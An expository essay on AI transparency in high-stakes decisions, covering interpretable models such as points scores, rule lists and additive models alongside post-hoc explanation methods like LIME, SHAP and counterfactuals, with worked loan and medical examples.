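# Can high-stakes AI decisions be made transparent, and how much does it matter?

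## Black boxes, transparency and high-stakes decisions

The transparency of an AI system is the degree to which a given person can find out how and why it reached its output. Transparency becomes an issue wherever software helps decide who gets a loan, who goes free before trial, or whose scan needs a second look. For example, a bank might reject a woman's loan application because a computer model gave it a score below the bank's threshold. The applicant, the analyst who signed the refusal, the regulator who supervises the bank, and the developer who built the model would all have reason to ask what happened.

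### What each of them would need to know

An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why and what she could do to get one. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), which sorts the questions people ask of AI systems, labels these two "Why Not" and "How to be That". She also needs enough detail to check the bank's data about her and contest the refusal if the data are wrong. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people without AI expertise whom such decisions could affect, adds something less technical that people want to know, the intention behind the system.

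The analyst has to decide whether to follow the applicant's score, often in a few minutes. If the applicant has attached a letter from a new employer, the analyst cannot tell how far to adjust the score without knowing whether it already reflects the new salary. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes the same difficulty in American courts. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that judges consult in bail and parole decisions, does not account for how serious the current charge is. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know they have to. The analyst also needs a way to notice a bad score, because the typical failure in his position is overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong.

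The regulator is concerned with all the bank's decisions, so a single refusal is of little use to her. She wants to know whether the bank turns down equally creditworthy people more often in one group than in another, what data went into the model, and how the bank tested it.

The developer needs to know whether the model works for reasons that will continue to hold. Rudin cites a medical team who found that their chest x-ray network was picking up the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicates the type of machine and has no medical content. Such a model can do well in testing and then fail in a hospital with different equipment. This hazard is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it handles in use.

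*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives the same four audiences from European law and notes that they differ in how much time they have as well as in expertise. An analyst needs something short before deciding, whereas an applicant who contests a refusal can study a longer account afterwards. Too much information makes an explanation of a single decision less useful. Other lists divide people slightly differently. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) adopts an existing division into developers, users, deployers and affected parties, and matches it to roles in the EU's AI Act, while *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds managers and auditors. Explanations may still not reach the people who most need them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reported, from interviews with organisations that used explanation methods, that explanations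 of single decisions went overwhelmingly to engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release.

### What a trained model is

A model is a formula with three parts: inputs (the facts about the applicant), parameters (numbers that fix how the inputs combine) and an output (here a score). An invented example is small enough to work by hand:

score = 2 × income in tens of thousands + years of credit history − 3 × missed payments

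Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by adding 2 points for every 10,000 of income and 1 for each year of credit history, then subtracting 3 for each missed payment. It lends at a score of 10 or more. An applicant who earns 40,000, has five years of credit history and has missed two payments gets 8 + 5 − 6 = 7, so the bank refuses her. The numbers 2, 1 and −3 are the formula's parameters. In machine learning, a training procedure sets the parameters. The developer supplies records of past loans, including which borrowers repaid, and the procedure adjusts the parameters step by step until the formula's errors on those records are small.

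A neural network does the same kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. Hundreds or thousands of these units work side by side in a layer, and each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs until the last layer produces the score. In the small formula a missed payment always lowers the score by three points, but in a network it may lower one applicant's score a great deal and leave another's unchanged, because the rest of the second applicant's application has left the units that respond to missed payments at zero. A person could not state what any one parameter means without referring to the others.

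The networks behind today's chatbots have billions of parameters, all stored in a file that the developer can copy. With the same inputs and settings, an engineer can replay a computation and log every intermediate value. But reading out a billion numbers at one a second would take more than thirty years, and it wouldn't explain why a loan was refused. Engineers lack a description of the computation that is both true and short enough for a person to hold in mind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, concedes that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

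### Secret models and complex models

A black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. Rudin distinguishes two causes that are often confused. The model may be too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner may keep it secret.

Rudin uses COMPAS as an example of a model that is secret but not very complex. The score draws on more than 130 factors and its formula is a trade secret, but experts designed it by hand from surveys. Rudin infers from the documentation that people could follow the formula if the owner published it, though she has only indirect evidence while it remains secret. An open-weight language model is the reverse case, since anyone can download all its parameters but nobody can follow how it gets from a question to an answer.

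Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A court or legislature can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, which would help a good deal with a model like COMPAS. For a large network, the same order would produce only a file of numbers. Disclosing a complex model still has some value, because outsiders can learn which variables it uses and probe its parts, whereas with a secret model they may not even be able to submit test cases. Secrecy and complexity also reinforce each other. As Rudin observes, competitors can easily reconstruct a secret formula with few variables, so a firm that sells secret scores has a reason to make them complicated.

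Complexity is a matter of degree and depends on the observer. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) counts the Allegheny Family Screening Tool among the systems that experts can inspect. The tool scores Pennsylvania families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect using a logistic regression, a close relative of the small loan formula above, and auditors can see which variables push a score up. The paper also warns that a regression with thousands of variables can be too complex for anyone to understand, as can thousands of intersecting benefit rules written by officials. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines opacity relative to the observer. A model may be opaque to its developers, to experts in the field where it is applied, or to lay users, and each is a separate failing. An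 applicant could therefore be unable to understand a published regression that is perfectly clear to the regulator.

### Three routes to understanding

One way to avoid a black box is to build a readable model, one simple enough that a person can follow its whole computation. Researchers call such models "inherently interpretable". Examples include the three-term loan formula, a short list of if-then rules, and the kind of points table doctors use at the bedside.

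Another way is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method computes afterwards. Two forms are common. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. The small formula shows these shares directly (income +8, credit history +5, missed payments −6), but for a network a separate method has to estimate them. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision. The refused applicant would have reached 10 points with one missed payment instead of two, or with an income of 55,000. Both statements are true, but the second is more useful to her because she can look for a better-paid job but cannot undo a missed payment. Rudin objects to relying on counterfactuals because the lender does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant, and so does not know which one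 to tell her.

The third route is mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained neural network from its parts. It examines the network's internals, whereas a post-hoc explanation such as a counterfactual can be produced by submitting altered applications and seeing how the score changes. The work has spread well beyond universities. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every company at the frontier of AI development now has a team trying to figure out what its own AI is doing.

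An explanation of one decision, which specialists call "local", differs from an explanation of the whole model, which they call "global". A loan applicant mostly needs the local explanation and a regulator the global one, and a bank can provide either without the other. Rudin describes a credit model made of hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, any one of which is enough. The full model would take pages to print, yet the bank could tell a refused customer that she had a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent accounts, and that would be a complete and correct reason for her refusal. The bank could also publish a thorough manual on the model's training data, error rates and intended uses without helping her understand her own case.

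An explanation also has to be faithful to the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually produced the output, and it is easily confused with agreement with the model's predictions. Suppose a second, simpler model predicts the bank's refusals from postcodes alone and gets nine in ten right, because postcodes in that city track income. It predicts well but is false as an explanation, since the bank's model never used the postcode. Rudin gives a more serious example. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history alone could come with an "explanation" that people get high scores because they are black. This explanation might match the predictions closely, because both inputs correlate with race in the data she has worked with. An unfaithful explanation can also hide a model's reliance on something it should not use.

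Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, offer another kind of explanation, which the applicant may find the most persuasive. Many write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the answer, and any of them will give reasons on request. Rystrøm and colleagues caution that such text is not guaranteed to reflect the real basis of a decision, however authoritative it sounds.

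### What makes the stakes high

Nobody needs a detailed explanation of why a streaming service recommended a particular series. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* uses that example to show where explanation matters little, and the investigation of a serious accident to show where it matters a lot, since an explanation can help establish who was responsible and prevent a repeat. The European Commission's expert group on AI took a similar position in 2019, tying the need for explanation to the context and to the severity of the consequences if the output is wrong.

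Besides its severity, a harm weighs more if it is hard to reverse and if it falls on someone who did not choose the risk. A missed tumour may be past treatment by the time anyone notices. A defendant whom a judge detains because of a mistaken score can lose his job and home within weeks, and he had no say in whether the court bought the software. A refused loan is milder on all these counts, because the applicant approached the bank herself and can usually try another lender, though a refusal that costs a family its house is still serious. Rudin also notes that a prisoner may serve years too long because of an error in a complicated score while the company that sold the score suffers nothing, which gives the company little incentive to be careful.

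A duty to explain can also do harm, because it may push a bank or a hospital towards a simpler model. If that model is less accurate, its extra mistakes hurt people too. High stakes therefore strengthen the case for both transparency and accuracy.

### Two questions and five views

Whether anyone can make high-stakes AI systems transparent is a separate question from whether transparency matters as much as intuition suggests. Transparency could be possible but unimportant. For example, a bank might publish a formula that any customer can follow, while all the real protection comes from outside checks on whom it refused and who repaid. Transparency could also be important but impossible. If a defendant has a right to reasons and the only accurate model is one that nobody can follow, the defendant still has that right, and the court may have to do without the model. So an argument that networks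 are too complex to explain does not show that explanations are dispensable, nor does a proof that people deserve explanations show that they are possible.

There are five views on whether high-stakes AI decisions can be made transparent and how much that matters. Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, because an explanation added to a black box afterwards can mislead. Defenders of post-hoc explanation reply that a black box is acceptable if the people it affects get a usable account of their own decisions. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, and backers such as Amodei, expect that people can learn to decipher the networks themselves. A fourth group thinks a system's tested performance matters more than any explanation of it. Afroogh and colleagues belong to this group to the extent that they want experts to verify and certify how a system performs. Many lawyers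 and philosophers hold that people are owed reasons for decisions that seriously affect them, whether or not the reasons make the decisions more accurate.

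## The view that high-stakes decisions need models people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that anyone who must justify high-stakes decisions should build a readable model from the start instead of trying to explain a black box. Her case concerns both the limits of added explanations and how much readable models can do. The second point is easiest to judge by looking at the models themselves.

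### The trouble with an added explanation

An explanation simpler than the black box it describes must differ from it in some cases. If a bank's explanation matched its black box for every applicant, and for the same reasons, the bank could discard the black box and score people with the explanation instead. If the explanation is right for nine refused applicants in ten, the tenth receives a false account of her refusal and can't tell that it is false. Rudin concludes that none of the ten can trust the explanation, and that it gives them no reason to trust the black box either.

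A bank could catch some of these failures by checking that the explanation and the black box give the same output in a given case. It would miss the others, because two formulas can calculate the same answer in different ways, as happened with the postcode model. The argument is weaker against counterfactual explanations, which come from running the black box itself and so can be exactly true of it.

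Even an accurate explanation can leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that mattered to a network's output. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". The maps don't show how the network used the highlighted pixels.

She also complains that complicated models make clerical mistakes more likely. If the people who fill in COMPAS's 130-odd items mistype one in a hundred, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. With five items, about 5% would. Adding an explanation doesn't prevent these errors, and it gives the staff two models to troubleshoot.

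For Rudin, a readable model is one whose form is constrained so that people in a given field can understand it. The right constraint differs between fields, so she offers no general definition. For tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests, the usual constraint is sparsity, meaning few terms, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) exempt advertising and tasks where a person can check and correct the output afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart on a scan, from the need for readable models.

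### Points scores

The simplest readable model in wide use is a points score. Doctors in intensive care use one called 2HELPS2B to estimate a patient's risk of having a seizure in the next 24 hours. A neurologist checks the patient's EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, for certain patterns. The right-hand column shows the points for an invented patient who has had seizures before and whose EEG shows two of the patterns.

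| Item | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Any pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 | 0 |
| Epileptiform discharges (spikes typical of epilepsy) | 1 | 0 |
| Any of three named patterns, such as periodic discharges on one side of the brain | 1 | 1 |
| Patterns with fast or sharp activity on top of them | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **4** |

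The doctor then looks up the total:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

This patient's risk is 73%. If the neurologist is unsure about the brief rhythmic discharges, the doctor can see how much that doubt affects the estimate, because without them the score is 2 and the risk is 27%. The percentages follow the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of a seizure by about 2.7.

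A computer program chose the score's items and points, although the result looks like something a committee of doctors might have drawn up. Ustun and Rudin (2016) describe the program, RiskSLIM, in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*. It used 5,427 recordings made in 41 hospitals, with 87 possible inputs. RiskSLIM searches for the whole-number points that make the predicted risks best fit the recorded outcomes, with a small penalty for each item. Developers can add conditions, and here they allowed at most six items and ruled out any score in which a known danger sign lowered the risk.

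The usual shortcut is to fit a model with decimal weights and round them afterwards. Rounding can remove an item, since 0.4 becomes 0, and it can distort the risks. RiskSLIM searches whole-number weights directly and calculates how far its result could be from the best possible one. When the doctors asked for a version with at most four inputs that were easier to check, the new score ranked patients slightly less well. Its AUC, the chance that a patient who goes on to have a seizure scores higher than one who does not, was 0.801 instead of 0.819. The program had proved that no score meeting their conditions fitted the data better, so the doctors knew how much those conditions worsened the score. According to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, other teams have since validated the original score in critically ill patients, although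 hospitals still make too little use of the continuous recordings for which its developers designed it.

### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that the user tries in order, stopping at the first that fits. Rudin compares COMPAS with a rule list that a program called CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida.

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
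2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with three prior offences matches the second rule, so the list predicts an arrest. A 40-year-old with the same record matches none of the three rules, so the list predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of each kind of error on the Florida data.

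The list is short because CORELS puts a price on length. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of one rule, measured in error. With λ at 0.01, a further rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point. On 1,000 training records, the program would accept a fourth rule that corrected 15 mistakes and reject one that corrected 8.

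Finding the best rule list is hard because there are too many possible lists to try them all. Older programs for rule lists and decision trees add one condition at a time and never go back to fix a bad choice. In an example from Rudin and colleagues, a tree built this way for a standard test problem had 16 end points and got 69% of new cases right, while a fully optimised tree had 9 end points and got 73%. A developer who tried only the older program might blame the readable form for errors caused by the search. CORELS avoids this problem by proving that whole families of lists cannot contain the best one, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

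Anyone who reads the Florida list can see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those who have never committed an offence. Many people would call that unfair, and a defence lawyer could say so in court. COMPAS might treat young men just as harshly, but a lawyer would struggle to show it because its formula is secret.

### Additive models

Points and rules handle measurements such as age or temperature crudely, because they cut them into steps. A generalized additive model gives each input a curve of its own:

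g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

x₁ to xₚ are the inputs, f₁ to fₚ are the curves and β₀ is a baseline. E[y] is the expected outcome, which is a probability for a yes-or-no question. The function g converts E[y] to a scale on which the contributions add up. For probabilities, that scale is usually the log odds, the logarithm of E[y] / (1 − E[y]).

To read a curve, one finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and takes the curve's height there. A height above zero raises the estimated risk, and one below zero lowers it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presents such a model for the risk of dying from pneumonia. A total of −2.20 on its scale corresponds to a 10% risk, which is roughly average. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. An 86-year-old who is otherwise average therefore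 has a total of −1.85, or a 14% risk, and a 40-year-old has −2.47, or 8%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, enough to raise the older patient's risk to 30%.

A separate curve for each input cannot show that age matters differently for people with cancer, so Caruana and colleagues added terms for pairs of inputs. Each pair becomes a heat map, with one input along each side and colour showing the pair's contribution. Their program fits the single curves first, then ranks the pairs by how well they account for the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs for pneumonia. On the map for age and cancer, risk is highest for the youngest patients with cancer, but it rises with age among patients without cancer.

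The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, is the modern version. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it is trained. The program takes one input, fits a very small decision tree to the errors the model still makes, and uses the tree to adjust that input's curve slightly. It then moves to the next input, and cycles through the whole set many times. Because each of these trees uses a single input, the result is one curve per input, however many trees went into it. The program repeats the process on different samples of the data, averages the curves, and then adds the pairs of inputs it has found useful. To make a prediction, the finished model looks up one number for each curve and each pair and adds them.

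### Asthma and pneumonia

Advocates of readable models most often cite a case that began in the mid-1990s. A large project in the United States tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

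The project was also testing a program that learned rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its output, and one night it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers took the rule to the doctors at their next meeting, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma so dangerous for pneumonia patients that hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home asthmatics, whose low death rate depended on the intensive care they would no longer get.

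A neural network trained on the same records would have hidden this, and testing would not have revealed it. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk scored higher for doing so. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) points out that such a model suits a health insurer, who wants to know how patients will fare under the usual care, but is dangerous when doctors use it to decide what care to give.

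The researchers knew several ways to repair the neural network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received prompt treatment and been rated low-risk as a result. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same asthma pattern but stored it in a single weight that they could change.

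When Caruana and colleagues revisited the problem in 2015, using 14,199 patients, 46 inputs and an additive model with pairwise interactions, the asthma effect reappeared. The model also revealed two similar effects that the original project had missed, as chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to protect patients too. They suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. A developer can fix such a term by deleting its curve or having a doctor redraw it, without changing the rest of the model. Readability did not reduce accuracy in this case, as the model ranked patients slightly better than the random forests and boosted trees they compared it with.

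The case is strong evidence that a dangerous pattern can pass a test on held-out patients, but weaker evidence that readability is enough to find one. The team caught the asthma rule because the doctors already knew that asthma was a risk. Even in the most readable model, they might have missed a false pattern about a blood value whose effect doctors were unsure of. Also, no one looked inside the neural network. The researchers inferred that it had learned the asthma pattern because a weaker program had, which is plausible but doesn't show how much the network relied on that pattern.

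### Why a simple model may be there to find

Simple models are unlikely to match the accuracy of complex ones in so many fields by luck, and Rudin offers an explanation that does not assume the world itself is simple. Her explanation rests on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. If the best model for a task is wrong in 30% of cases and the margin is one percentage point, the set includes every model with an error of up to 31%. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to cases where many different models are about equally accurate, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

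She argues that a limited set of records is not enough to distinguish the best model from many that come close, so the Rashomon set is often large. Its members differ widely in form and in their predictions. Such a set probably includes some models that a much simpler model could imitate closely. That simpler model would be nearly as accurate, so it would belong to the set too.

Noise makes this more likely. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on later events, such as an illness or a layoff, that no application form records. An elaborate model cannot predict these events any better than a simple one. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that noisier data lead to a larger Rashomon ratio, which is the share of all models under consideration that fall in the set. The paper notes that the ratio is often large for tables of data in criminal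 justice, healthcare and lending.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that where the set is large, most standard algorithms perform about equally well and simple, accurate models exist. A bank could therefore run a handful of standard algorithms as a test. If they perform about equally well, the slower search for a readable model is probably worthwhile. For some kinds of model, including decision trees, researchers can now list or represent the whole set, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), so a developer need not rely on probability.

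The argument shows that a simple, accurate model probably exists, but doesn't guarantee one for a particular dataset. It is most convincing for data in tables. In images, a single pixel means nothing by itself and neural networks have a clear lead, so Rudin proposes a different kind of readable model. Her group has built networks that label a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head or the throat, with typical parts from training images and adding up the similarities. A person can check each comparison but cannot follow how the network measures similarity. Rudin and colleagues distinguish models that people can understand fully from those they can understand only in part, and often prefer the first kind.

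A large Rashomon set also makes it unclear which of many equally good models people should interpret, a problem that *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) traces to Breiman. A readable credit model shows how the bank actually scores people, but not why people default, because an equally accurate model might use other facts. That other model might also have approved the woman the bank refused. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) treats the variety as an advantage, since developers can choose among the good models for fairness or simplicity and check how much a variable matters across all of them. That helps the bank choose well, but the applicant might still ask why it chose the model that refused her.

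### A conditional ban

Rudin suggests turning this argument into a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A company that sold the black box anyway might be liable for something like false advertising. She also suggests a milder rule, that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds, and the seller would have to try a readable model.

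The proposal is narrower than the title of her paper suggests, because it permits a black box that is more accurate than a readable model. She doubts this would happen often, and wrote that in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice, power grids and credit she had not met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Her main worry is the money that firms make from secret scores, so she suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model. She concedes that the stricter rule could drive companies away if lawmakers applied it too broadly, and that many organisations have no analyst who can build a readable model. The proposal also leaves open how close two models' performance must be to count as the same, so a hospital and a software vendor could disagree about whether an extra half a percentage point of accuracy justifies a model that no doctor can follow.

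### When a readable model misleads

A model can be easy to read even when few people understand its inputs. Any nurse can add up the 2HELPS2B points, but only someone trained to read an EEG can say whether the patterns it scores are present. Records can mislead experts too. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero, which means that staff did not measure it or assumed it was normal. Someone who didn't know this would conclude from the heart rate curve that patients whose hearts had stopped were doing well. Caruana and colleagues also warn that their curves describe correlations, not cause and effect, and that some would change shape if a developer added or removed a related input.

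Rudin and colleagues reply that a developer should expect to revise both the data and the definition of readability, preferably by showing experts several models and asking why they prefer one. Such a revision produced the four-input seizure score. Either side can cite the heart-rate curve, since its strange shape led the researchers to discover how the hospitals had coded the data. Rudin and colleagues also think a readable model need not be short. They cite earlier work suggesting that people distrust very simple accounts of complicated matters, and suggest that a lender might combine several small models, such as one for length of credit history and another for past defaults. In their view, a readable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and some will decide not to.

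The number of terms is a harder problem. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms, which they accept is too many for experts to examine carefully. They therefore sort the terms by how much each adds to a given patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% risk, the top four were all counts of hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. They say fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient. The sorted list shows the model's own arithmetic, so a doctor need not wonder whether it is faithful, as she would with a post-hoc explanation. But she sees only the terms that matter for her patient, and a mistaken term that lowers a patient's risk, as asthma did, would not appear among the reasons for a high score.

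## The view that a black box can be explained one decision at a time

A doctor who reads only the terms that matter for her patient is already relying on an explanation of one prediction rather than of the whole model. Defenders of post-hoc explanation think most people want this kind of explanation, and that a separate method can produce it for any model. A bank could then use whichever model best predicts who will repay and still explain each refusal to the applicant.

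*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) agrees with Rudin that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A large neural network cannot serve as its own explanation, so explaining it requires a simpler substitute. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) adds a practical argument for methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs. They will work on models that nobody has invented yet, and a developer can use them to compare very different models in the same terms.

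Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from the person a decision affects, such as a loan applicant. She may want to understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change before she applies again. They think she can do all three without knowing how the model works inside, and they doubt that anyone could explain the workings of a network with millions of parameters to her anyway. Explaining only her case also lets the bank keep its formula secret, which removes a common reason for refusing to explain.

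### A loan model small enough to check

Suppose a bank's model estimates an applicant's risk of default based on whether she has high debt and whether she has missed a payment. The bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%.

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Low debt** | 10% | 25% |
| **High debt** | 15% | 45% |

High debt alone adds 5 points to the lowest risk of 10%, and a missed payment alone adds 15, which would make 30% for someone with both. The model gives 45% because it adds extra risk when both problems are present. Large models combine their inputs in the same way, but this model is a table with four entries, simple enough that anyone can compare an explanation with what the model does. The applicant discussed below has both problems, so the bank refuses her.

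### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The program makes many altered copies of the application, each with some of the facts removed at random, and runs every copy through the black box. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original. Then it fits a short linear formula to the black box's outputs, and the numbers in that formula are the explanation. More exactly, LIME looks for the simple model g with the lowest value of

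Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, z is an altered copy and π(z) is the copy's weight. The usual weight is e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply forbid explanations with more than a fixed number of words.

In the loan example, suppose the program tries each of the four combinations once and halves the weight for every fact it changes. The applicant's own case has weight 1, the two cases with one problem have weight ½ each, and the case with neither has weight ¼. The best-fitting formula is

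risk = 3.3 + 15 × (high debt) + 25 × (missed payment)

This gives her a risk of 43.3%, slightly below the model's 45%. If all four cases had counted equally, the two numbers would have been 12.5 and 22.5. A linear formula cannot reproduce the extra risk from having both problems, so LIME's explanation depends on how the developer sets the weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated the method on a program they trained to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It got 94% of held-out posts right, but LIME's explanations listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the program's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained without many of these accidental clues got 69.0% of the web pages right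 but only 88.6% of the newsgroup posts, so a developer who went by test accuracy would have chosen the worse program. As with asthma and pneumonia, the program had learned a bad pattern despite a good test score, but here the researchers found it without a readable model.

LIME's inventors acknowledge two limits. If the black box labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, an explanation that can only highlight patches of the image will miss the reason. If the model behaves irregularly even close to the case in question, no linear formula will be faithful, although LIME can measure and report how well its formula fits. Wachter and colleagues, who also defend explaining single decisions, doubt that local approximations suit lay people. They found that such approximations can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when the model has only one input.

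### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee's version, SHAP, takes the difference between the model's output for one person and a reference output, and divides it among the facts about that person. It starts from the reference, adds the facts one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. These changes depend on the order in which the facts are added, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

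The refused applicant's risk is 35 points higher than that of someone with neither problem, and the explanation has to account for that difference. The two facts can be considered in only two orders.

| Order | Change from high debt | Change from missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 10% to 15%: 5 points | 15% to 45%: 30 points |
| Missed payment first | 25% to 45%: 20 points | 10% to 25%: 15 points |
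| **Average** | **12.5 points** | **22.5 points** |

The general formula for the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is always ½, so the debt's share is ½ × (15 − 10) + ½ × (45 − 25) = 12.5, and the missed payment's share is ½ × (25 − 10) + ½ × (45 − 15) = 22.5.

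Lundberg and Lee defend this way of dividing the total by proving that Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the output being explained, a missing input must get a share of zero, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. LIME with ordinary weights does not meet all three, as the 43.3% showed, but Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make LIME's formula produce Shapley values.

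The shares depend on what the applicant is compared with, and the proof does not specify a comparison. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average prediction. If half of all applicants had high debt and half, independently, had missed a payment, the average risk would be 23.75%, and the same applicant's shares would be about 8.1 points for debt and 13.1 for the missed payment. Both sets of shares are correct, but they are measured from different starting points. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample. In practice, SHAP often performs well compared with other explanation methods. When Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to rebuild models' predictions from their explanations, SHAP came closest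 on real data with correlated inputs.

A Shapley value is an average over several comparisons, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if one fact changed. The model gives someone with high debt and no missed payment a risk of 15%, so the bank would have approved the applicant's loan if she had not missed a payment. But she could easily misread her shares. If she subtracts the missed payment's 22.5 points from 45%, she gets 22.5%, which is still above the bank's limit, and she might wrongly conclude that the bank would have refused her even with a clean record.

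### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation answers that question directly. In the method that Wachter and colleagues propose, a program holds the model fixed and searches for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one and y′ is the output the person wants. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The last term, d, measures how much the application has changed. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the inputs, after dividing each by how much that input typically varies between people. This measure favours changing a few facts and leaving the rest alone, which makes the result easier to read.

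The choice of distance measure strongly affects which counterfactuals the method produces. One test of the method used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With an ordinary squared distance and race restricted to its two recorded values, the program proposed impossible grade averages, such as −1.6. With the suggested measure, it left the earlier grades alone and changed the exam score. For the black students it also changed their race to white, which proved that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals never changed race, although they came from the same network. So a counterfactual can reveal that a model uses a protected characteristic, but one that leaves the characteristic unchanged is no evidence that the model ignores it.

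For the loan applicant, two changes would lead to approval:

- If she had not missed a payment, her risk would have been 15%.
- If she had not missed a payment and had low debt, her risk would have been 10%.

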